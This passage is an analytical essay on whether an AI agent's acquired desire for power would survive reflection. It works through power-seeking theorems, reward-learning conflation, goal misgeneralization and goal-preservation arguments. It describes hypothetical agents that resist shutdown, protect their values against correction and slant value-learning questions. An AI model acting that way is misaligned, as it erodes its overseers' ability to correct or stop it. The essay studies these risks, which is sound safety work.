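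Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has power equal to the average reward, 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in takes the better one and gets 2/3 on average. A very patient agent with a choice of three gets 3/4, and with a choice of $n$ it gets $n/(n+1)$. Each extra option adds less power than the one before. If every unit of resources provided one such option, doubling from 512 to 1,024 units would raise the agent's power only from 0.998 to 0.999. But an agent that wanted resources in proportion to their amount would care more about that doubling than about the previous nine together. An agent with a terminal desire for resources can therefore keep seeking more long after more has stopped being much use for other goals.

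The theorem is about what "most" goals favour, counting over the goals made by taking a reward function and swapping which states get which rewards. For example, suppose going left at a fork leads to final state A, and going right leads to a choice between final states B and C. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Going left is best in the two where A gets the 3, and going right is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if the options on one side of a fork include a copy of those on the other side, then every goal that favours the smaller side has a counterpart, made by swapping rewards, that favours the larger side. Under the theorem's conditions, the smaller side can never be optimal for a majority of the rearranged goals.

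The result also applies to shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one permanent "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. So for most reward functions, a patient agent does best by staying alive, even if its goal is unrelated to the game's usual score.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. It requires finitely many states, an agent that always knows which state it is in and acts optimally, and an environment with the right kind of symmetry. It also counts rearranged goals equally, even though designers and training make some goals far more likely than others. The researchers acknowledged that the results don't prove that superintelligent AI agents would seek power. Turner and Tadepalli later relaxed the assumption of optimal behaviour. They argued that power-seeking tendencies arise in many kinds of decision-making that can be redirected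 towards different goals, including in systems that have learned from experience.

Even within the theory, gaining power isn't always the best way to achieve a goal. In one small environment from the original paper's appendix, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going northeast leads to one with a power of 2/3. But going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions. An agent that wanted power strongly enough for its own sake would go north even when doing so served its other values less well.

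This gives qualified support to the premise that a desire for power seldom obstructs other values. Where the conditions hold, a desire for more options leads to the best choice for most goals. But a reflecting agent has particular goals and faces many decisions over its lifetime. If its goal gives state A the highest reward, going right is a mistake for that agent, even if it is the best choice for most other goals. The agent's removal gain depends on both how often it makes such mistakes and how much it loses from them.

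### Different kinds of power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney takes a more general approach that doesn't require rewards to add up over time. He defines an agent's power as the range of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does, and some extra ones, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer the position with more lotteries. If the larger range extends the smaller one in every direction, practically any agent will prefer the position with the larger range and accept at least a small risk to get it.

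Tarsney applies this to other convergent values. If an agent that survives can always do nothing, surviving gives it at least the options it would have had by dying. Free information can't reduce its options, since it can always ignore what it learns. A desire for survival or knowledge that became an end in itself might therefore be as compatible with an agent's other values as a desire for power is. That would weaken the case for singling out power, but it would fit the broader idea that convergent values outlast idiosyncratic ones.

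However, most real choices close off some options while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. The proof compares two positions, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each.

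An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with all the others should prefer the position that lets it rule an outcome out, because the other position leaves a 1/12 chance of the outcome it dreads. An agent that cares about achieving one particular outcome should prefer the position that lets it promote an outcome, because this gives it a 1/4 chance of success instead of 1/9. Without knowing which sort of goals an agent has, we can't say in general which position gives it more power in a sense that predicts its choice.

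A desire for power for its own sake that comes from training would be for some particular kind of power, such as money, control over computers or influence over people. If training mostly rewarded an agent for making ambitious projects succeed, it might come to want the power to bring things about. But if its other values were mainly about avoiding a few disasters, the power to prevent things would be more useful to it. It would then often pursue the wrong kind of power for those values, and could gain a good deal by dropping the desire. It would gain little by dropping the desire only if the power it wants for its own sake is the kind its other goals need.

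The mismatch matters less as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can both prevent and promote outcomes, so no other position would serve any goal better, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. But in a world where many agents hold power, like the human world today, pursuing power is risky and rules out some desirable things, such as a quiet private life. An agent reflecting on its values in such a world would more often find that its desire for power conflicted with them.

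The agent might also find that its power came at other people's expense. Tarsney notes that this needn't happen. If a group of friends ordering pizza are so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion, each of them has complete power over the toppings, and no one's power reduces anyone else's. But when people want different things and won't give way, one person can get what they want only if the others can't prevent it. If the agent also cares about those people, gaining power over them may harm something it values.

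### Being useful and being worth the price

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad mainly objects to using theorems of this kind as evidence that AI agents would disempower humanity. One objection is that the theorem of Turner and colleagues concerns agents seeking a better position from which to achieve their goals. Those goals could be to benefit humanity or save the whales, so the theorem doesn't establish that an agent would take power away from people. Thorstad also mentions the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The first objection barely weakens the claim about reflection, which doesn't depend on catastrophe. If anything, it supports the claim, because a benevolent agent might find a desire for options compatible with its benevolence.

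Thorstad's objections to counting goals are more relevant. In one thought experiment, the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that an agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most agents would choose to go there, and so that designers could avoid the danger by offering it instead of shutdown. But a sensible agent would probably see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, in which case the number of states it can reach is a poor guide to how useful they are to it.

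A defender of the theorem could reply that real resources open up possibilities that matter to far more goals than counting sheep does. That is plausible, but it assumes something about what agents care about that the theorem doesn't establish. A terminal desire for options could lead a reflecting agent to keep open thousands of options that are equally good by its other values. Maintaining them would take effort without serving those values.

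Thorstad also argues that rearranging an agent's goals reveals little about the real agent. Someone might be willing to help an old lady across the street and horrified at the thought of robbing her. Swapping the values they place on these two acts would make them a robber, but that doesn't show they could easily have turned out that way, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes doesn't make it any likelier. Likewise, if training reliably gives an agent certain values, most rearrangements of them may be irrelevant. This is a strong objection to predicting an agent's goals by counting possible rearrangements. It is a weaker objection to the claim that power would be useful for whatever goals the agent does have, but that claim has to rest on facts about those goals.

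An example from Thorstad shows how much depends on a desire's strength. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but that is no reason to expect Thorstad to rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Suppose that for someone with these values, the stolen money would be worth 10 to their projects, and violating their scruples would be worth -100. The robbery would be worth -90 overall, so they don't rob the bank.

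Suppose this person also comes to love money for its own sake. If this love is mild and adds 50 to the appeal of the robbery, they still don't do it, and the removal gain at this decision is zero. If it is strong and adds 120, they rob the bank and their other values lose 90, so the removal gain is 90.

This follows from the definition of removal gain. When the gain is zero, the agent's actual policy is already one of the best for its other values, so the terminal desire can at most decide between equally good policies. The desires that fit most easily with the agent's other values therefore change its behavior least. If a desire for power makes the agent do anything that is worse by its other values, the removal gain must be positive. An agent therefore has some reason to drop the desires that would most worry an overseer.

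In the example of the ten doublings, even a very strong desire for resources causes no loss, but only because the agent never has to part with them. The zero in the table covers only the ten periods in which the agent gathers and reinvests. The model doesn't yet include the point when the agent must spend its resources on the things it wanted them for.

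## A three-state example in which valuing the means defeats the end

After ten doublings, the agent in the earlier model has 1,024 units of resources, and its other values favor spending them. Suppose its desire for resources is strong enough to make it keep them all. It then spends nothing on its other values. If it had dropped the desire, it would have spent all 1,024 units on them, a larger gain than from dropping any other value in the table.

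*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, contains a small example in which even a weak desire for the means for its own sake defeats the end.

### Staying at the means

The example is a Markov decision process with three states. In the *common state*, the agent gets no reward. The *instrumental goal* gives a reward of −1 per step but is the only way to reach the *terminal goal*, which gives a large reward, $M$. In the common state, the agent can stay or try to move to the instrumental goal. If it tries to move, it has only a small chance of succeeding and otherwise remains where it is. At the instrumental goal, it can stay for as many steps as it likes or move to the terminal goal, and that move always succeeds. From the terminal goal, it has to return to the common state.

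Let $M$ be 20 and the chance of leaving the common state be 1 in 100 per step. The best policy is to always move. A full round then takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns $20-1=19$, or about 0.19 per step.

Now suppose the agent gets some reward $x$ for each step at the instrumental goal, instead of paying 1. Going round earns $(20+x)/102$ per step and staying earns $x$, so staying is better when

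$$x>\frac{20+x}{102},\quad\text{or}\quad x>\frac{20}{101}\approx 0.198$$

An agent that gets 0.2 per step from the means and 20 from the end will therefore stay at the means forever. The end is worth a hundred times as much as a step at the means, but the agent can reach it only about once in a hundred steps. Staying at the means loses 1 per step under the original rewards, which is the worst possible result in this environment.

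### Mixing reward with value

The paper describes this mistake as conflating *reward*, which is what the agent earns in a state, with *value*, which is how much the best policy will go on to earn from that state, compared with its long-run average. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1 but a high value, because the terminal goal is one step away. If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 18.6 and the terminal goal about 19.8. A mistaken reward function $\hat r$ conflates reward $r$ and value $V$ if, apart from rescaling or adding a constant,

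$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V$$

where $\beta$, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1.

With 7% conflation, the instrumental goal appears to be worth $0.93\times(-1)+0.07\times 18.6$, or about 0.37 per step, which is enough to keep the agent there. The agent stays if conflation is above a threshold of just over 6%. This figure isn't in the paper, but it follows from the formulas in the appendix. When $M$ is large and the chance of leaving the common state is small, the threshold is roughly $1/M$ plus that chance, in this case 5% plus 1%. More generally, the paper's first theorem is that an agent that maximizes $\hat r$ will end up losing 1 per step, however slight the conflation, if $M$ is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

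The second theorem is about how conflation arises. A common way to teach an AI system what people want is to show them two short stretches of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and find rewards that would explain their answers. The method assumes that people compare only the rewards within each stretch, but they also consider where each one leads. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give the example of a robot on a grid with a treasure in one corner. Someone choosing between two short paths that both stop before the treasure would probably prefer the one that heads towards it. The theorem assumes that people compare single moves from the same state and consider the value of the next state. With unlimited data, and enough comparisons to connect all the states, the learned reward function is then the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation.

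According to the third theorem, an agent trained on such a reward function in the three-state environment will stay at the means forever unless $M$ is very small. If the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100, any $M$ above about 1.01 is enough to keep the agent there. If people compare longer stretches, the method learns some mixture of reward and value instead.

### Where this could happen

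The paper attributes the failure to two properties of an environment. Some states give a high reward but the agent can't visit them often, and others have a high value and are easy to revisit but give a reward well below average.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder to reach a key that is needed to complete the level, and completing the level ends the game. In an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In another game, Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding and seldom jumped up to catch the suspect.

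The paper describes a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists might begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then gradually lengthen the time. An AI that learned from their transcripts might value the short abstentions themselves. Since a cured patient would stop coming, the AI could get more of what it values by repeating the short exercises forever. The paper also describes a hypothetical case in which people want an AI system to shut down. If the system learned to value steps towards shutdown, it might keep taking such steps without ever shutting down.

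These examples are only suggestive. The theorem about slight conflation applies only to the three-state environment, and the researchers leave a general version to future work. They think learned rewards in real settings are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They expect a well-intentioned provider would notice and fix the therapist's behaviour, although the therapist might then fixate on another instrumental goal.

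### From a mistaken model to an agent's own values

The paper is about a machine with a mistaken model of what a person wants, not an agent examining its own values. Applying it to an agent that wants power for its own sake is an inference that requires letting $r$ stand for the agent's other values and $\hat r$ for all its values together. The arithmetic carries over because it depends only on what the agent maximizes. The theorem about learning from people's choices doesn't carry over, so it isn't evidence that agents will terminalize power. Unlike the machine in the paper, an agent with a terminalized desire still has its other values and can check its actions against them.

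In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that itself seems to have acquired the means as a goal. They trained it in mazes containing keys and chests. Each chest took one key to open, and the agent earned a reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The researchers then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it got distracted by the pictures of the keys it already had, in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those.

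The agent usually opened chests along the way, so this is a weaker case than staying at the means forever. It may also have learned some other goal that produced the same behaviour. But the experiment shows that a desire for the means can go unnoticed when the means are scarce. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers what would happen if keys were rewarded for their own sake in a similar environment. With 3 keys and 10 chests, the agent would collect keys somewhat too early but still go on to open chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it would usually make long detours for keys it didn't need.

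### When power has to be given up

Power conflicts with an agent's other values in this way only if the agent must give up power to get what the power is for. Money is like this, because spending it means giving it up, but an agent can often use influence and knowledge without losing them. If the terminal goal in the three-state example led straight back to the instrumental goal, the agent could alternate between the two, earning $(20+x)/2$ per step. It would then stay at the instrumental goal only if $x$ were more than 20, a threshold a hundred times higher than before.

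How easily the agent can regain its power also matters. If it had a 1-in-2 chance of leaving the common state at each step, instead of 1 in 100, it would stay at the means only if the reward for doing so were more than 6.7 per step. A terminal desire for power is therefore most harmful when power builds slowly and gets used up when the agent acts on its other values.

It also matters whether the agent wants to *have* power or to *gain* it, because only a desire to have power leads to hoarding. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that an agent's best policy stays the same if each move earns a bonus equal to some score for the new state minus the same score for the old one. An agent that enjoyed gaining power and equally disliked losing it would fit this description. Its pleasure on reaching the instrumental goal would cancel out its displeasure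 on leaving, so it would gain nothing by staying. An agent that enjoyed gaining power but didn't mind losing it might keep giving it up in order to win it back. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the similar example of a soccer-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

### The difference that foresight makes

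In the original example, agents with and without the desire behave identically for the first hundred steps or so, because both are trying to leave the common state. An agent that reviewed its values during this time and looked only for present conflicts would find nothing wrong with the desire. The conflict appears when the agent reaches the instrumental goal, where the desire favours staying and its other values favour moving on. By then the agent has the power, and the desire is strong enough to determine what the agent does with it.

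An agent that finds out late would lose nothing if it reviewed its values again on arriving at the means and dropped the desire. But by its other values, it loses about 1.19 with every further step there, 1 directly and 0.19 that it could have been earning. Over a hundred steps, it loses as much as six trips to the terminal goal would earn. The agent may also have little inclination to review its values again, since it is doing very well by its values as a whole.

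A far-sighted agent would foresee the loss and, if it judged the desire by its removal gain, would have a strong reason to drop it before acquiring any power. In the example of the ten doublings, it would drop its desire for resources before its green-paint habit, because the desire would eventually harm its other values more than twice as much as the habit would. This is a serious problem for the claim that power is especially likely to survive reflection, because the claim holds less the more carefully an agent thinks ahead.

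The far-sighted agent might postpone the change, since the desire does no harm while the agent is gathering power. But it would have to trust itself to make the change later. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, quotes a historian's account of Andrew Carnegie and the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson, who both promised themselves they would retire at a certain level of wealth and then kept going. Carnegie eventually gave away over 90% of his fortune, so breaking such a promise doesn't have to mean hoarding forever.

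Foresight can also make hoarding more likely. An impatient agent at the instrumental goal would be tempted by the reward of 20 on the next step and care little about the long wait afterwards. If $\gamma$ is the discount rate, the agent stays at the means only when

$$x>\frac{20\,(1-\gamma+0.01\gamma)}{1+0.01\gamma}$$

For a perfectly patient agent ($\gamma=1$), this gives the same threshold as before, about 0.2. An agent that weights each step 90% as much as the one before would stay only if $x$ were more than about 2.2. So a weak desire for power could completely determine a patient agent's actions but leave an impatient agent's actions unchanged.

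In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a related conclusion about AI systems with a fixed but imperfect goal. Under their conditions, random behaviour is safe but a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe, because finding the extreme outcomes that the imperfect goal favours takes competence.

Foresight therefore helps an agent serve whichever values it uses to decide. An agent that foresees the hoarding has more reason to drop its desire for power if it consults only its other values, but more reason to keep the desire if it also consults that desire.

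### Hoarding some and spending some

In the three-state example, the desire changes the agent's behavior only if it adds at least about 1.2 per step to the appeal of the instrumental goal, enough to cancel the penalty of 1 and reach the threshold of 0.2. Above that level, the agent never reaches the terminal goal again, and the removal gain jumps from zero to 1.19 per step. The change is abrupt because the thousandth step at the means is worth as much to the agent as the first. Most human desires weaken as people get more of what they want, and an agent's might too.

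Carroll's paper contains a simple model of this, in which a person divides their wealth $w$ between spending and keeping. In the worked example, spending $c$ is worth $-1/c$ to them and keeping $k$ is worth $\log(1+k)$. Both have diminishing returns, but the appeal of spending fades faster. The best amount to spend is

$$c=\frac{-1+\sqrt{1+4(1+w)}}{2}$$

or everything, if the person has less than this. Applying the formula to different amounts gives the following results. The removal gain is how much better the person would do by the value of spending alone if they spent everything.

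| Wealth | Spent | Kept | Share kept | Removal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 55% | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 71% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 9.6 | 90.4 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 1,024 | 31.5 | 992.5 | 97% | 0.03 |

An agent with these values and only one unit of resources would spend it, so if it judged its love of wealth by its behavior then, it would conclude that the desire was harmless. After ten doublings, it would have 1,024 units and hoard 97% of them. But the gain from removing the desire peaks at around four units and then falls. At 1,024 units, the 31.5 units the agent spends already nearly satisfy its other values, so it would have little reason to drop the desire.

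Now suppose the agent's other values don't have diminishing returns, for example because each unit pays for one more patient's treatment. If treating a patient is worth 1 and keeping $k$ units is worth $20\log(1+k)$, the agent keeps 19 units out of 1,024 and spends the other 1,005 on patients. Dropping the desire for power would pay for only 19 more treatments. The total loss in the three-state example requires both that desire and the agent's other values to stay strong however much of either the agent gets.

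Ma and Toda (2025), in *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption*, proved more general results about the share of their wealth that the very rich spend, using a model with many periods and uncertain returns. If the appeal of wealth fades more slowly than that of spending, the share spent falls towards zero as wealth grows, however weak the love of wealth is. If the two fade at the same rate, the share usually settles at a constant level, lower than it would be without the love of wealth. If the appeal of wealth fades faster, the love of wealth eventually stops affecting the share. For an agent that expects to become very powerful, the initial strength of its desire for power may therefore matter less than how quickly that desire fades as it gains power.

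Many rich people seem to hoard wealth. *Resolving New Keynesian Anomalies with Wealth in the Utility Function* (2019) quotes John Maynard Keynes's description of savings as a cake that "was never to be consumed". In the US surveys that Carroll analysed, the richest 1% of households didn't noticeably run down their wealth in old age, and almost none of the wealthy elderly people without children said they spent more than their income. Carroll concluded that such people either want wealth for its own sake or get something else from having it, such as power or status. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations, because someone who saved to keep control of a company or to endow a university would behave much like someone who wanted wealth for its own sake.

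## Gandhi's pill: would an agent protect a desire it acquired by accident?

A far-sighted agent could avoid hoarding by dropping its desire for power before it gained any power, but only if it were willing to. A thought experiment by Yudkowsky suggests that agents are generally unwilling to give up their desires. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows this and expects that he would kill if he took it. He doesn't want people to die, so he refuses. He would be glad of the pill after taking it, but he makes the choice based on what he wants now.

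Moral beliefs raise the same issue. According to Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, taking a pill that changes what someone thinks is right shouldn't change what is right, so nobody should take a pill that makes murder seem right on the grounds that murder would then be fine. The entry also accepts that people can learn more about what is right and change their minds for the better. So someone who judges changes by their present values can still welcome some, such as those that come from learning something.

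Gandhi might accept the pill in unusual circumstances. The forum writer erratio imagines that he is the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a dangerous AI. Gandhi would then have reason to take the pill if he wants as few people as possible to die, but not if he wants never to kill anyone himself. erratio also describes a depressed man who, like Gandhi, judges a change by his present values and so refuses a cure. Since this reasoning protects the man's depression as well as it protects Gandhi's pacifism, an agent's determination to protect a value is no sign that the value is worth having.

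### The pill in reverse

Suppose an agent wants power for its own sake, and someone offers it a pill that would remove this desire and leave its other values alone. Gandhi's choice was easier. He presumably cares about the people he would kill, so he would refuse the murder pill even if he set aside his aversion to killing and consulted only his other values. For the agent that wants power, the choice depends on whether it consults all its current values or sets aside its desire for power.

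The earlier agent spends 1,005 of its 1,024 units on treating patients, each worth 1 to it, and keeps the other 19, which are together worth $20\log 20$. If it took the pill, it would treat 1,024 patients and keep nothing.

If the agent judges by all its present values, including its desire for power, refusing the pill is worth $1{,}005+20\log 20$, or about 1,065, and accepting is worth 1,024. It refuses, and would need the equivalent of about 41 extra treatments to change its mind. If it judges only by its other values, accepting is worth 19 more treatments than refusing, so it accepts unless the effort and risk of the change outweigh that gain. If it mainly wants its values to be simple and coherent, it might accept to get rid of a redundant desire, or refuse because it had merged narrower desires into its desire for power.

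An agent may also have some choice of which standard it uses. If it expects that consulting only its other values would lead it to take the pill, it would do better, judged by all its present values, not to reflect in that way. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes a similar problem with AI systems that learn their values by asking questions. Such a system might avoid a question, or word it in a way it expects to change the answer, because its present values favour some future values over others. An agent that loved power could likewise examine its values at length without ever asking whether giving up power would serve its other values better.

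People don't always defend their desires like this. Many smokers would gladly take a pill that ended their craving for cigarettes, and would hardly mind losing the pleasure of smoking. Whether an agent would protect an accidental desire for power depends largely on whether it sees the desire as Gandhi sees his pacifism or as these smokers see their craving.

### Why agents might keep their goals, and when they might not

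In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems of many designs would try to keep their utility functions unchanged. In his example, an arsonist alters a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The original agent would go to great lengths to prevent this, because destroying books instead of collecting them is a very bad outcome by its values. *Instrumental succession* explains that Omohundro's "drive" means a tendency, not a conscious motive, although some critics thought the word suggested one. Bostrom restated the drives as instrumental values, and in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) called the drive to keep one's goals unchanged "goal-content integrity". An agent has a reason now to prevent changes to its final goals, because it will probably stop working towards its present goals if they change.

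Neither of them thought that this reason always wins. Omohundro described three exceptions:

- The agent's utility function refers to itself. An agent might, for example, want its own utility function to have a certain form.
- Storing the utility function uses up a substantial share of the agent's resources, and part of it will almost certainly never matter. The agent might then delete that part.
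- A change would make a threat credible. An agent that came to want revenge, even at a high cost to itself, could deter attackers who knew this.

Bostrom also noted that an agent might change its goals because storing them takes resources, or because it has goals about its own goals, such as wanting to become more compassionate. He added that other people may be able to tell what an agent wants. The agent could then benefit from changing its goals to become a more trustworthy partner, or because others have preferences about what its goals should be.

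The exception for storage costs is awkward for the argument about power, because an agent that already seeks power as a means seldom needs a separate desire for power to tell it what to do. The desire made no difference during the ten doublings, so an agent that was short of memory and expected to keep growing might delete it. The agent would have less reason to delete a strange desire that affected its actions, such as an urge to paint things green. However, the space a desire takes up is probably trivial for most agents, and a desire for power starts to affect what the agent does once it has to choose between spending its resources and keeping them.

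### Desires chosen at random

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), tested these claims on an imaginary agent called Sia, whose desires are completely unknown. Each possible outcome has a number for how well it would satisfy Sia's desires. The numbers are random and independent, with the same average for every outcome and an equal chance of falling above or below that average by any given amount. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

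In a single choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. A bias towards keeping its desires appears only when it has a later choice to make. Suppose the agent, Sia, will choose between prizes *a* and *b*, but can first swap its desires for new ones that favour *a*. If it swaps, it will get *a*. If it keeps its present desires, it will get whichever prize it now prefers. Sia may also care about whether its desires change, so it has three outcomes to compare: swapping and getting *a*, keeping and getting *a*, and keeping and getting *b*. Gallow concludes that Sia is more than 50% likely to keep its desires. If the strengths of its desires for the three outcomes come from the same distribution, the probability is 2/3, because each outcome is equally likely to be the best and two of them involve keeping. With ten prizes, it would be 10/11.

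Turner and colleagues' measure of power gives the same fractions for an agent choosing among several final states. An agent that changes its desires in effect lets someone else make its later choices. If Sia could bind its later self to take *b* regardless of what it then wanted, swapping would leave both prizes available, and the bias would disappear.

Gallow also found a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to many different outcomes, its expected utility averages over many random numbers and usually ends up near the middle. When the numbers are normally distributed, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

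$$\lVert P_A\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that act $A$ leads to outcome $W$. This is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and 1/2 for an act with four equally likely outcomes. An act with a wider spread is more likely to be the best of three or more options, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be modest. In one of the paper's illustrations, Sia has a 38% chance of choosing one of three acts, 33% for another and 29% for the last. An agent might therefore be slightly less likely to take a pill whose effects on its later choices were hard to predict, provided that it had more options than taking or refusing it.

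Gallow assigned no probabilities to the decisions an agent might face, so the paper doesn't establish how often the bias towards keeping desires would appear. In some decisions the bias is reversed. Suppose Sia wants only to press the button on its left as often as possible, but each press makes it want to press the button on its right instead, and pressing that button changes its desire back. Sia can't press the left button even once without letting its desire change.

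Gallow's example also replaces Sia's desires with new ones, whereas the pill for power removes one desire and leaves the rest. An agent that took it would still make many of the same choices. Where its choices would be the same, it loses nothing by leaving them to its later self, and in those cases the mechanism behind the bias gives it no reason to refuse the pill. Training also doesn't pick desires at random.

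In Gallow's model, an agent that wants power has the same reason to protect its desire as one that wants to dance the Macarena. Gallow found that an agent with random desires is biased towards keeping them and towards having more choices later, but found no general bias towards acquiring resources or surviving. The bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk death. Suppose Sia, an agent with random desires, can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Sia will probably play, because most of the possible plans begin that way.

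### Can an agent fail at a goal it has given up?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require agents to protect their goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The case for goal-content integrity relies on means-rationality, since it is supposed to hold for any final goal. But they argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

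In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day and doesn't press it. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops. She worked towards the goal for as long as she had it. An agent that takes the pill to remove its desire for power is in the same position, because afterwards it no longer wants power and so can't be failing to get something it wants.

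The obvious objection is that Marian went wrong on the first day. She still wanted a blue wall, knew that she wouldn't finish it unless she pressed the button, and didn't press it. Southan and colleagues accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will later lack the means to your goal. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because Marian no longer has the goal of painting the wall by the time it goes unpainted. Critics reply that means-rationality requires taking the necessary steps towards what you want now, so Marian's mistake is complete when she decides not to press the button, whatever she wants the next day.

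The critics seem right about anyone who really wants the wall to be blue. But there is some support for the idea that an agent can rationally resolve a conflict by dropping a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses the view that rationality forbids only the combination of having an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending to take that means. An agent can avoid this combination by intending the means, dropping the end, or giving up the belief. One objection is that these options aren't equally rational. A student who wants to pass an exam but not to study would be foolish to resolve the conflict by deciding that studying is unnecessary. Dropping the wish to pass seems more reasonable, though most people would still expect a reason for it.

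Another reply is that an agent may rank whole futures by its present values. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, $V_0$ the agent's present values and $V_t$ the values it will have at time $t$. An agent might maximize either of these sums:

$$E\Big[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\Big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad E\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big]$$

An agent that maximizes the sum on the left judges the future by what it wants now, so like Gandhi it will resist most changes to its values. Everitt and colleagues proved a result of this kind for self-modifying agents. An agent that maximizes the sum on the right judges each moment by what it will want then, so if it could, it would rewrite itself to want something very easy to get.

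In discussion of the paper, Southan replies that its claim is narrow. Keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and future AI systems may well rank futures by their present values. Southan accepts that this would give them a reason to protect those values. The paper denies only that means-rationality by itself requires agents to do so, and it does not predict what they will do. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it leaves the practical worry about power-seeking AI mostly intact, because AI systems that judge the future by their present values would have this reason whether or not rationality required them to judge it that way.

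The debate raises the question of what kind of desire training would produce. Most hungry people wouldn't mind a pill that took their hunger away, because they want food only while they are hungry. Gandhi, by contrast, wants people to stay alive whatever he himself may come to want. The urge to make a score counter rise seems more like hunger, and an agent might let it go without resistance. A learned desire for power could be of either kind. An agent that is only attracted to whatever resources are within reach has no particular reason to care whether it will still feel that attraction next year, but one that wishes to be powerful in the future will expect the pill to frustrate that wish. Power often takes a long time to build, so training that rewards patient accumulation might favour the forward-looking kind. That would be one reason to expect an agent to defend a desire for power more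 than a passing urge, though it applies equally to any other forward-looking desire, such as one for the colour green.

### What could protect power in particular?

These arguments for keeping a goal apply to every terminal value, or at least to every forward-looking one, so they don't show that a desire for power is especially hard to remove. Showing that would require a further argument about how the desire for power differs from other terminal values.

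Power could help an agent defend its desire for power, but only against someone who tries to force the pill on it, and it would protect the agent's other values too. After the ten doublings, an agent that was content to paint later would have the same 1,024 units to defend its love of green.

The other candidate is that an agent would keep gathering power as a means to other ends after dropping the desire for it. This is why the pill would do so little for its other values, but it also means that the agent would give up less power by taking it. The following comparison is an original analysis, not a published result.

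In the earlier notation, $\pi^*$ is the agent's best policy with value $k$ included, and $\pi_{-k}$ is its best policy without it. By all its present values, including $k$, the agent's loss from dropping $k$ is

$$L_k=w_k\,[\,U_k(\pi^*)-U_k(\pi_{-k})\,]-G_k$$

The first term is the upper limit on the removal gain, $G_k$. In the patient example, the first term is about 60 and the removal gain is 19, so their difference is the loss of about 41 found earlier.

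Power is useful for other goals, so an agent might gather almost as much of it without wanting power for its own sake. A pill that removed that desire would then barely change how much power the agent gathered, and the agent would have little reason either to protect the desire or to drop it.

The table applies this to the ten doublings. It measures the desire for resources by adding up the units the agent holds in each period, which comes to $2+4+\dots+1{,}024=2{,}046$ by the end of the growth. An agent without the desire would hold just as much until then, and then spend everything on its other values. The agent that loves green waits until the growth ends to buy 68 units of paint.

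| Desire | Satisfaction if the agent keeps the desire | Satisfaction if it takes the pill | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green things | 68 | 0 | 100% |
| Resources, keeping 100 units for ten more periods | 3,046 | 2,046 | 33% |
| Resources, keeping all 1,024 units for ten more periods | 12,286 | 2,046 | 83% |

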